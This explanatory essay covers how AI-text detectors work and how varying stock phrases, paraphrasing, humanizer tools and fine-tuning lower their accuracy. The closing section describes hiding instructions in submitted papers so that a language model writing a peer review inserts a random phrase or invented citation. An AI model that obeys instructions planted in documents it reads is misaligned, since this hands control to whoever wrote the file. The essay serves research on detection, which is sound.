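Varying the frames makes an estimate for a whole collection less accurate and can reverse the verdict on a single text. Frames organise a text and carry little of its content, so a writer can replace them with almost no change in meaning. A frame-based detector checks only for the frames on its list, so replacing those frames removes its evidence. If the list is published, writers and developers can see which frames to avoid.

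### Frames are cheap to replace

In "It is important to note that the drug raises blood pressure", the first six words mark the claim as important, and deleting them leaves the claim intact. "Firstly", "secondly" and "finally" number the steps of an argument, and paragraph breaks can largely replace them. Some frames carry meaning, since a reader may miss a contrast without "on the other hand", but "however" and "but" signal the same contrast. English has several conventional phrases for most of these functions.

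Varying the frames takes some effort, because a good substitute has to be familiar to readers but missing from the detector's list. These are easy to find if the list is short, but harder to find if it has thousands of entries.

A more serious difficulty is that writers can replace only the frames they notice. "It's important to note that" stands out to anyone who has read about chatbot prose, but "rather than" looks like ordinary English, even though GPT-6 Astra overuses phrases of this kind.

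In the earlier example of a detector with 50 independent frames, each frame was five times as common in machine text as in human text, and flagging 2,000-word texts with eight or more occurrences caught 78% of the machine texts. If a writer notices and replaces only half of the occurrences, the average count falls from 10 to 5, and the same rule catches 13%. For 500-word texts, where the cutoff was four, the share caught falls from 24% to 4%. A detector with a low false positive rate flags only texts with unusually high counts, so a writer can escape it without finding every frame.

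The result is different if all writers overlook the same half of the list. The builder can then limit the count to those 25 frames, which occur on average five times in a 2,000-word machine text and once in a human one. Flagging texts with six or more occurrences catches 38% of the machine texts and wrongly flags about 0.06% of the human ones. The detector keeps about half its original power while writers keep overlooking those frames.

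The order of the frames may also survive rewording. A text that states a claim, gives three reasons, concedes a point and sums up still follows that plan after its writer has changed every phrase that announces a step. A search for listed phrases can't find the plan, though a program that worked out what each sentence does might.

The evidence that something like this persists is indirect. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested SurpMark, a detector that tracks how the predictability of words changes through a text. On three sets of texts, paraphrasing lowered its score by less than one point out of 100. But two rival detectors lost only between one and five points, so the paraphrases may have been mild. The predictability of successive words also differs from the order of an argument, so evidence that one persists is not proof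 that the other does.

### What remains for the detector to count

The invented example with frames A, B and C shows how completely a verdict can change. A machine text that contains all three has a likelihood ratio of 60, and if 10% of the texts in the pile are machine-written, the probability that a machine wrote this one is 87%. Now suppose someone replaces the three frames and leaves everything else alone. The detector finds none of them and calculates how often that happens:

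- in machine texts, 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.426
- in human texts, 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.822

The likelihood ratio is 0.426/0.822, or about 0.52. The initial odds of 1 to 9 become 0.52 to 9, so the probability that the text is machine-written falls from 10%, before the detector counted anything, to about 5%. Three small changes have divided the odds by about 116, although a machine wrote all but a few words of the text.

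The figure of 0.52 is correct only if nobody edits their machine text. If everyone who used a machine removed these frames, all machine texts would lack them, as would 82% of human texts. The ratio would be 1/0.822, or about 1.2, and finding no frames would raise the probability from 10% to 12%. A builder who knew how many people edit could recalculate the ratio, but even the best possible result would be close to the initial guess of 10%.

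One objection is that if a program does the rewriting, its own habits enter the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) provides some evidence from Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text's words. Fast-DetectGPT separated machine documents from human ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and did just as well (0.96) after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the machine documents. When the researchers had every document paraphrased, including the human ones, the AUROC fell to 0.81, or 0.77 for the machine documents that had already been paraphrased once. They concluded that a paraphrase reflects the paraphrasing program more than the original text.

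*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that paraphrasing machine texts with the language model Mistral made them easier for a learned detector to catch. This result deserves less weight because the same detector wrongly flagged 76% of human academic texts. The detector may have reacted to elaborate wording, which the paraphrases had more of.

A frame-based detector can use the patterns a rewriting program introduces only if they are on its list. They may be, since a program could easily replace "furthermore" with "in addition", and a long list might include both. But if people use the substitute just as often as the program does, its likelihood ratio is 1, and adding it to the list doesn't help detection. The new patterns may also be spread thinly over many phrases, or may not involve frames at all. A learned detector could still use them, but a frame-based one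 could not.

### A ceiling on frame counts

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can do, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible groups of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls into the group and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

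A detector flags a group of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.24 and a false positive rate of 1%, for example, it can catch at most 25% of machine texts. AUROC is the average share caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. On a graph of the share caught against the false positive rate, the area that even the best detector can't reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives

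AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound holds for any two sources and any detector, however sophisticated. For a detector that checks for one frame, every text falls into one of two groups, with the frame or without it, and TV is just the difference between the two rates. The table uses frame A, which 6% of human texts contain:

| Share of machine texts with the frame | TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
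| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.711 | 25% |
| 12% | 0.06 | 0.558 | 7% |
| 6% | 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.558 | 7% |

Cutting the machine rate from 30% to 12% lowers the ceiling from 0.711 to 0.558, which is close to guessing. The ceiling rises again if machines stop using the frame altogether, because the frame then suggests a human writer. A detector that still treated the frame as a sign of a machine would do worse than guessing.

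Real performance is lower than these ceilings because most texts of both kinds lack the frame and get the same score. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.62 at the 30% rate and 0.53 at the 12% rate. Using more frames raises the ceiling. With A, B and C together at their original rates, TV is 0.822 − 0.426, or about 0.40, and the ceiling is 0.82.

These limits apply only to the frame data. Reducing a text to a few counts discards information, which can lower the TV between the two sources but never raise it, so the full texts may have a TV close to 1 even when the frame counts have a TV of 0.06. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) reports that learned measures of style worked much better on paraphrased text when their reference examples included paraphrased machine text. Commercial detectors and expert readers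 also use far more of a text than its frames.

Sadasivan and colleagues applied the bound to full texts and argued that as models get better at imitating people, TV will shrink and all detection will become harder. They acknowledged that nobody can measure TV directly for real prose because there are too many possible texts, so they tested four sizes of GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and found that the distance from human text fell as the model grew. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. This also discards information, so their figures may be far below the distance between the texts themselves.

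The forecast also depends on better models writing more like people, but tuning has usually moved chatbots' prose away from human writing. The theorem is sound, and it settles the question for frames because the distance there is easy to calculate, but it leaves open whether detection in general will fail.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that more text can rescue detection. If the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. Frame A at the reduced machine rate of 12% illustrates this:

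| Texts from the same source | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.558 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.726 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.959 |

Ten texts with varied frames provide about as much evidence as one text did before the frames were varied. A hundred would be enough for a fairly good detector, but they would all have to be by people or all by machines, and each would have to be independent of the others. A teacher with one essay can't use this result. It is more relevant to estimates for large collections, although those contain both human and machine writing.

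### Published lists become guides

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public guide to the signs of AI writing. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes Humanizer, a plug-in that uses this guide to tell Anthropic's Claude what to avoid. According to the Ars Technica report quoted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, the plug-in covers 24 patterns, and its developer said it was "really handy" that Wikipedia had collected them. It took very little effort to use the detection guide to disguise machine prose, although the plug-in's popularity doesn't prove that it works.

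Developers can use lists in the same way on a larger scale. Paech and colleagues, for example, trained a model against its own overused phrases. Such training affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of the list.

Published papers show the effect on individual words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several other words became much less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after researchers pointed them out in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors had begun selecting or editing a model's outputs.

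*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found a similar pattern but explains it differently. By 2024, 11 of 17 well-known marker words had more than doubled from their level in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 had fallen below that level. The study attributes this mainly to changes in the models, because only some of the words declined. But authors who avoided the most notorious words would produce the same pattern, so the evidence can't separate the two explanations. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) leaves both explanations open. It found that "underscore" was still very common in full papers. It suggests that "delve" and "showcase" sound less academic, so authors may replace them or models may avoid them in academic contexts.

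The list loses its value to a detector's builder no matter who made the change. The continued rise of "significant" is more encouraging for the builder, since it suggests that people avoid the famous words and leave the dull ones alone. Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar pattern, since it has almost stopped using the em dash but still uses nearly as many markers as the version before it. Publishing a list of the best-known frames therefore leaves others to detect. But the builder has to keep finding new ones, and they will tend to be phrases that people also use, with likelihood ratios closer to 1.

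A builder could also keep the list secret. People would then take longer to learn which phrases to avoid, but anyone with comparable collections of human and machine texts can compile a similar list, and Graphite's is already public. Secrecy would also be unfair to anyone accused on the basis of the detector's results. A student can't answer the charge that an essay contains suspicious phrases without knowing which phrases they are.

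### People who disguised their own style

A decade before ChatGPT, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested whether untrained writers can defeat stylometry. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, they recruited 45 people through a website that pays for small tasks. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of their earlier formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the second, they described their day while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour on average.

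The study then used three methods to identify the author of each passage from the earlier writing. When participants hid their style, two methods did no better than guessing. One used only nine simple measures, such as sentence length and readability, and the other used writers' choices among synonyms. The third used 557 measures, including the frequencies of 403 function words, and stayed above chance. The imitations were also effective, and one method attributed up to 67% of them to McCarthy.

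Participants said afterwards that they had tried to "dumb down" their writing, and the measurements showed shorter sentences and simpler words. These changes affected most of the nine simple measures, but a method with hundreds of measures had more unaffected measures to use. This fits Mosteller and Wallace's preference for common function words and suggests that a detector limited to a few conspicuous frames relies on the kind of evidence that people can most easily change.

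However, the original experiment overestimated the effect of disguise. Its baseline was how accurately each method recognised the participants' earlier writing, and a method can do this partly from the subject matter because people often write about the same things. The disguised passages were on a set topic, so some of the fall in accuracy came from the change of topic rather than the disguise.

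*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) corrected this by adding a control group. All 65 participants described their neighbourhood, and they were randomly assigned to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy. With ten possible authors, the method correctly attributed 40% of the normal passages and 20% of the disguised ones. Guessing would get 10% right, so disguise removed about two-thirds of the method's advantage over guessing. The groups were small, at 17 to 27 people each, but disguise lowered accuracy, as it had in the original experiment.

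Machine translation was less effective in 2012. Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back into English, and accuracy typically fell from about 65% to 50% for two of the methods. Some of the translations were nonsense. The replication used a newer translation system, which mostly preserved the meaning, and translation through Japanese worked about as well as imitating McCarthy. Automatic rewriting improved a good deal in the roughly seven years between the two experiments, and today's language models are far better at it.

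In an earlier calculation using the Federalist Papers, Kacmarcik and Gamon needed only 14 changes per 1,000 words to move a paper's attribution from Madison to Hamilton, according to Brennan and colleagues' account of *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*. The figure is best read as a lower limit on the work involved, because Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the word counts, not the text, and so didn't have to fit the new words into readable sentences.

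The comparison with machine text is imperfect. Someone editing a chatbot's essay should have an easier task than the participants, who were hiding lifelong habits they may never have noticed. The editor is changing the chatbot's habits and can look up the best-known ones. However, the participants wrote new passages, while an editor may leave most of the machine's sentences unchanged. Those sentences would help a detector that uses the whole text, but they would help a frame-based detector only if they contained frames on its list.

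### The test that is still missing

The closest study of machine text is *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026). One of its detectors used more than 60 measures of style. One measure, "AI phrase density", was the number of times per sentence that a text used any of 16 listed phrases, such as "it is worth noting" and "in summary". XGBoost, a program that combines the results of many small decision trees, learned how to weigh the measures.

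Baidya and colleagues used two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs human answers from Reddit with answers by a small Mistral model. The researchers matched the human and machine answers for length.

| Training collection | Test collection | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HC3 | HC3 | 0.9996 | 99.3% |
| ELI5 | ELI5 | 0.997 | 97.3% |
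| HC3 | ELI5 | 0.863 | 72.5% |
| ELI5 | HC3 | 0.904 | 72.8% |

The detector was almost perfect on the kind of text it was trained on and much weaker on the other collection. The two collections differ in both the model and the range of questions. But about 69% of HC3's question pairs also come from the Reddit forum behind ELI5, so the change of model may account for much of the drop. That would fit the finding that each model family has its own markers.

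The near-perfect scores are not evidence that the 16 phrases are enough, because Baidya and colleagues don't report a result for the phrases alone, or for the other measures without the phrases. They list phrase density among the most informative measures, along with the frequency of connecting words and the variation in predictability between sentences. They credit that variation for the detector's performance on unfamiliar text.

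They also examined rewriting. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote 200 machine answers from each collection. A light version reduced formulaic structure, and a heavy version went further and removed numbered lists and formal transitions. This comes close to deliberate variation of text frames, although it changed many other things too. But the published results cover only five neural detectors, which are learned detectors that take in the words of the whole text. There are none for the detector with phrase density. The AUROCs for HC3 were:

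| Neural detector | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

In Baidya and colleagues' table, light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of ten comparisons, including all five on ELI5. The exception was DistilBERT on HC3, which fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although their text states that the AUROC never fell for any detector or collection. They suggest that the increases occurred because the rewriting model added stylistic patterns of its own, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately.

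Heavy rewriting lowered most of the scores, but on HC3 four of the five detectors still caught at least 87% of the rewritten texts, while DistilBERT's share fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. These shares overstate the detectors' accuracy because the threshold used also flags many human texts. BERT's average score for human answers was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its error figures imply that most individual scores were close to one end or the other, so it must have flagged roughly a quarter of the human answers. At the 1% false positive rate that a university might want, BERT could catch far fewer rewritten texts.

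Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, did use a 1% false positive rate. They point out that Baidya and colleagues rewrote only machine text, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector is responding to the original author or to the rewriting. They started with 1,800 human texts and added three matching versions of each: a machine text, that text rewritten by the same model, and the human text rewritten by that model. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the original machine texts and 78.3% of the rewritten ones. For Binoculars, which compares probabilities from two language models, the rate fell from 93.5% to 83.0%.

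Other kinds of rewriting have hurt detection more. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) found that paraphrasing hurt Binoculars more than any other detector it compared. Perrone and Romano had each model rewrite its own text, which may have preserved that model's habits. Neither study tested a frame-based detector, and results for detectors that use every word don't show how one would perform.

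A direct test would fix a list of frames and a threshold in advance, using texts that are then left out of the test. Researchers would vary only the frames in new machine texts, and readers would check that the meaning had stayed the same. Making the same changes to matching human texts would show whether the detector was reacting to the author or to the editing. The main result would be the share of machine texts caught before and after the changes, at a false positive rate of 1% or less. Based on the arithmetic, that share should fall steeply, but the size of the fall depends on how many of the listed frames ordinary rewriting removes and how many new ones it adds.

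## What still identifies machine text after its frames change

Once someone changes the frames in a machine-written text, counting frames no longer helps identify it, but the claims, examples, paragraph order and nearly all the sentences stay the same. Experienced readers and detectors that analyze the whole text can still use these features. Some do very well on rewritten text, while others do little better than guessing.

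### What else there is to measure

After the frames change, a detector can still measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives each word in a text a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarizes these probabilities. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* used GPT-2 to score 200 texts and measured an average perplexity of 30 for machine text and 40 for human text. But the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 12 and 19. If both followed bell curves, perplexity alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.67.

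Most detectors therefore use more than a text's average predictability. According to the research group Epoch AI, which tested three commercial detectors in 2026, GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies across a text, much as Baidya and colleagues' detector did. Pangram and Originality.ai are learned detectors, so they can also use sentence structure, paragraph structure or anything else that separates human from machine writing.

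A learned detector's evidence can be spread thinly over the whole text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports a search for single-word swaps that would lower one detector's score. In 49 of 50 texts, the search found no swap that made a worthwhile difference. If the detector had depended on a few giveaway words, the search should have found them. This is only moderate evidence, because most of the scores were so close to the maximum that small effects would have been hard to see.

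Some of a model's habits may lie in what it mentions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The differences persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that the patterns are partly in the content. The classifier only had to choose among chatbots, so the result shows that models differ from each other in ways that survive rewording, but not how far those differences separate models from people.

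### Practised readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people can recognise machine prose. They collected 150 articles from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. In rounds of 60 articles, half of them written by humans, readers labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence and explained their decision.

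Four readers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written in the first round. That is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used the models for writing got no training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

The table shows the percentage of machine articles caught in each round:

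| Machine articles written by | Majority of five readers | Weakest and strongest reader | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 87 and 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80 and 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100 | 87 and 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| o1-pro | 97 | 17 and 100 | 100 | 77 | 87 |
| o1-pro, told to hide machine traits | 100 | 0 and 100 | 90 | 47 | 23 |

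The majority never flagged a human article, but with only 150 human articles, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Individual readers were less reliable. On average over the five rounds, one reader caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. A teacher with the same error rate who checked 2,000 honest essays would accuse about 110 students.

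The vote did better than the individual readers partly because they looked for different things. One reader watched for stock names, and either "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another judged whether the quotations sounded natural. Word choice came up in 53% of all explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Some of these cues involve frames, such as "not only ... but also", but others are unrelated to them. For example, the readers noticed that paraphrased articles always placed their quotations in the same position, and that journalists repeat "says" where models use more descriptive verbs.

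Relying heavily on vocabulary was risky. The reader who relied on it most caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles in the first round and flagged no human ones. In the next round, the same reader caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. This reader had never used Claude and didn't know which words it overuses.

For the final round, Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' clues into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The readers' majority vote still identified all 30 as machine-written. GPT-4o, used as a detector with the same guide, caught 3% of these articles. Without the guide it caught 7%, so the guide wasn't the only reason it failed. Still, this comparison is the closest test in this literature of what happens when a list of clues is published and a model avoids them. The clues no longer helped GPT-4o, but most of the readers could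 still recognise the articles by something else. One reader caught none, because they had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

These results come from five people reading professional journalism and the output of models from 2024. Nobody knows how the same readers would do with student essays or this year's models, though they did well with text from o1-pro, which none of them had seen before.

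### Trained detectors at their best

The most favourable evidence for software comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020, from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. Four models then produced passages of similar length and content. With a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, the error rates were:

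| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, depending on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas then ran every machine passage through a commercial tool that rewrites text to look human. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones. GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. The tool certainly changed many frames, so Pangram must have relied on something else. GPTZero's results show that a detector can use more than frames and still fail.

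A detector that wrongly flags none of 1,992 human passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, or three false accusations among 2,000 honest students. That rate is low enough to be useful, although half of the human passages came from old novels and none from student essays. Jabarian and Imas also report that Pangram missed only about 1% of machine passages when they capped false positives at 0.01%. A sample of this size can't measure such a low rate, so the cap only meant that Pangram flagged no human passages in the sample.

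The RoBERTa detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On news articles, it rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than actual machine text more often than not. Learned detectors therefore go out of date, just as lists of frames do, and Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race that will require regular new tests.

Epoch AI tested detectors on text from newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). When the models wrote from a short, plain request, Pangram missed none of 297 passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction.

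Epoch AI then asked the models to imitate particular authors. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing, missing between 24% and 29%. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. In about four in ten of its misses, Pangram judged the authorship "mixed". Epoch AI counted these as failures because a model had written every word, though a teacher who got that verdict would still have looked at the essay again.

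### When the habits themselves change

Asking a chatbot to imitate a writer does not change the underlying model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared this approach with training the model further. Chatbots wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. In one condition they worked from instructions and examples, and in the other the researchers had first trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works.

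| Detector | Prompted chatbots flagged | Author-tuned models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

Pangram, the most accurate detector in the other tests, missed nearly all the text from the tuned models. Xu and colleagues found that the same two detectors also classify text from base models as human. Both results fit the view that detectors recognise the effects of a chatbot's training on its prose. Further training replaced the chatbot's usual style with a novelist's. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of training and generating the text at $81 per author, which wouldn't stop many people.

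The researchers also asked 28 readers with training in creative writing which excerpts they preferred. These readers strongly preferred human writing to prose from prompted chatbots, and the higher an excerpt's detector score, the less they liked it. Countable features, mainly the density of clichés, explained only about 16% of that link, so most of it must have come from features that are harder to list. After the tuning, the readers preferred the machine's excerpts. They were judging quality and style, so the study doesn't show whether practised readers like Russell's would have recognised the excerpts as machine-written.

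Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that writing style still identifies machine text after most attempts to disguise it. Their detector measures style with a neural network trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Averaged over seven kinds of disguise, it had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT. It had the advantage of 100 undisguised samples from the model in question. But a version that used the same samples to compare meaning instead of style reached only 0.73, so most of the detector's lead came from measuring style.

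Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a system that rewrites text to imitate a specific person's writing. It evaded every detector they tried, including their own, when the detector had only one text to judge. With several texts from the same source, the machine's writing became distinguishable again. This agrees with the earlier calculation for frame A, and it would help someone examining an account with hundreds of reviews.

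### Why a rising score can hide a failure

Many studies of rewriting report only AUROC, which can rise even when a detector catches less machine text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested nine detectors on machine text that a paraphrasing program had rewritten once. AUROC rose for five of them, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, all nine caught fewer machine texts than before the rewriting. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, while the share of machine texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%.

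An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose four human texts score 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the detector flags only scores above 8 because the user wants no false positives. Four machine texts score 9, 9, 2 and 2. The machine text scores higher in 10 of the 16 human-machine pairs, an AUROC of 0.63, and the detector catches two machine texts. After paraphrasing, the machine texts score 9, 5, 5 and 5. They now score higher in 13 pairs, an AUROC of 0.81, but the detector catches only one. The AUROC rose because paraphrasing raised the two low scores, but the user is worse off because it also pulled one high score below the threshold.

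The study also paraphrased the human texts in the same way, since people use rewriting programs on their own prose too. With both human and machine texts paraphrased, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.81, lower than before any paraphrasing. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%.

In the same study, one detector flagged 98% of human texts that had been altered by inserting invisible characters, which disrupt the way a program divides text into words. The rate returned to 1% when the researchers removed those characters. Anyone running a detector should therefore clean the text first, but the 98% is not evidence about paraphrasing or style. The study tested no commercial detectors, and its machine texts date from 2024 or earlier.

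A November 2026 audit shows how differently detectors can respond to the same text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, started with 92 passages by US federal agencies. Language models rewrote each passage in an exaggerated machine style, and a "humanizer", a program meant to make machine text look human, then rewrote those drafts. The table shows each detector's AUROC against the human originals:

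| Detector | Machine drafts | After the humanizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |

The instructions for the drafts required connectives such as "Additionally" and "Furthermore" at the start of most sentences. Counting frames would probably have caught these drafts easily, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which use predictability, did barely better than guessing. On drafts by the newest models, they did worse than guessing, scoring 0.37 and 0.39. Predictability is therefore different evidence from frames, and a detector that uses it can miss repeated connectives that any reader would notice.

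Jev is a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced the text. It did best both before and after the humanizer, but it also called 24% of the human originals machine-written at its natural threshold of 0.5. When they raised the threshold to flag only 5% of the originals, it caught 57% of the humanized texts. They set that threshold on the same texts, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. No commercial detectors were run on these passages in the audit.

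### Traces left by the rewriting

In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, a system that rewrote text in a target author's style removed some of the original model's style but added habits of its own. The rewriting lowered the AUROC of their style detector from 0.98 to 0.87, but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92 because the words had become easier to recognise as a machine's.

The Mistral experiment in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* is weaker evidence. The detector still flagged 95% of the machine texts after three rounds of rewriting meant to make them sound more human. But verb diversity (the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs) rose from 0.766 to 0.924. The human average was 0.572, so by this measure the rewriting made the texts less human.

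But the rewritten texts contained only 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the machine texts and 62 in the human ones. As with the type/token ratio for bundles, the smaller count may explain much of the rise. This detector also flags 76% of formal human texts, so a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by only about 1.25. The paper describes the rewritten texts as easier to detect, but its figures suggest they were slightly harder. The detector had flagged all the originals, and its average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949 after the rewrite.

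Changed facts are another trace. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial humanizers and found that, depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents containing numbers, names or quoted passages had at least one of them altered. Many of the quoted passages were only sample phrases, but the range was still 11% to 58% without quotations. A teacher who knows the sources can ask the student about a wrong date, though it doesn't prove that a machine wrote the essay, since people get dates wrong too.

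Rewriting can itself leave signs of machine use, and the clearest example predates ChatGPT. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found scientific papers in which strange wording had replaced standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "profound neural organization" for "deep neural network", and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They suspected that the papers' authors had used software to translate, rewrite or generate text, and they found free websites that produced phrases of this kind. When they searched a large database of papers for 30 such phrases, the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching articles.

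A tortured phrase is a far better marker than a text frame. Hardly any computer scientist would write "profound neural organization" for "deep neural network", so a single occurrence is strong evidence that software reworded the text. It does not prove machine authorship, because someone may have run a human-written paper through paraphrasing software, as people often do to hide copying.

By 2024 the list had grown to about 3,000 phrases, according to *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024). A program called the Problematic Paper Screener now searches the scientific literature for them, and a person checks each hit. The check is necessary because some hits are innocent. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) discusses tortured phrases and quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it. Some listed phrases, such as "enormous information",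 also have legitimate uses. The list catches only clumsy rewriting, and a current language model is unlikely to replace a fixed term such as "deep neural network".

### Phrases planted by the reader

All these methods depend on estimates of how people write. A reader can avoid this problem by hiding an instruction in a document that the suspected author is likely to give to a chatbot. Rao, Kumar and colleagues developed such a method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) for conferences that forbid reviewers to use language models. The organisers choose a random phrase for each paper and hide an instruction in the file that tells any language model to include the phrase in its review. Reviewers who read the paper themselves don't see the instruction, so if the phrase turns up in a review, a model probably wrote at least part of it.

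One version uses a five-part opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". The parts have two, five, five, four and six options respectively, which makes 1,200 possible openings. All are stock frames that a human reviewer might well use, so an ordinary frame-based detector could not use them to identify machine text.

The openings are useful because they are chosen at random. Suppose a reviewer begins every review with "This paper addresses the problem". A detector that treated this opening as a marker would flag that person every time. If the organisers draw one of the 1,200 openings at random, the chance that they draw the reviewer's favourite is 1 in 1,200, whichever opening that is. The false positive rate therefore has a known upper limit, whatever people's habits are. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a habitual frame, because its false positive rate depends on who is writing.

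A rate of 1 in 1,200 is still too high for a large conference, because it would produce about eight false accusations among 10,000 human reviews. Rao and colleagues' alternative was an invented citation with a random surname and year, which has 109,989 possibilities and would reduce the expected number of false accusations to about 0.09. Models included the citation in 98.6% of the reviews they generated, averaged over the models and ways of hiding the instruction. When another language model paraphrased reviews that contained a planted phrase, over 94% of them kept it, far more than can be expected with ordinary frames.

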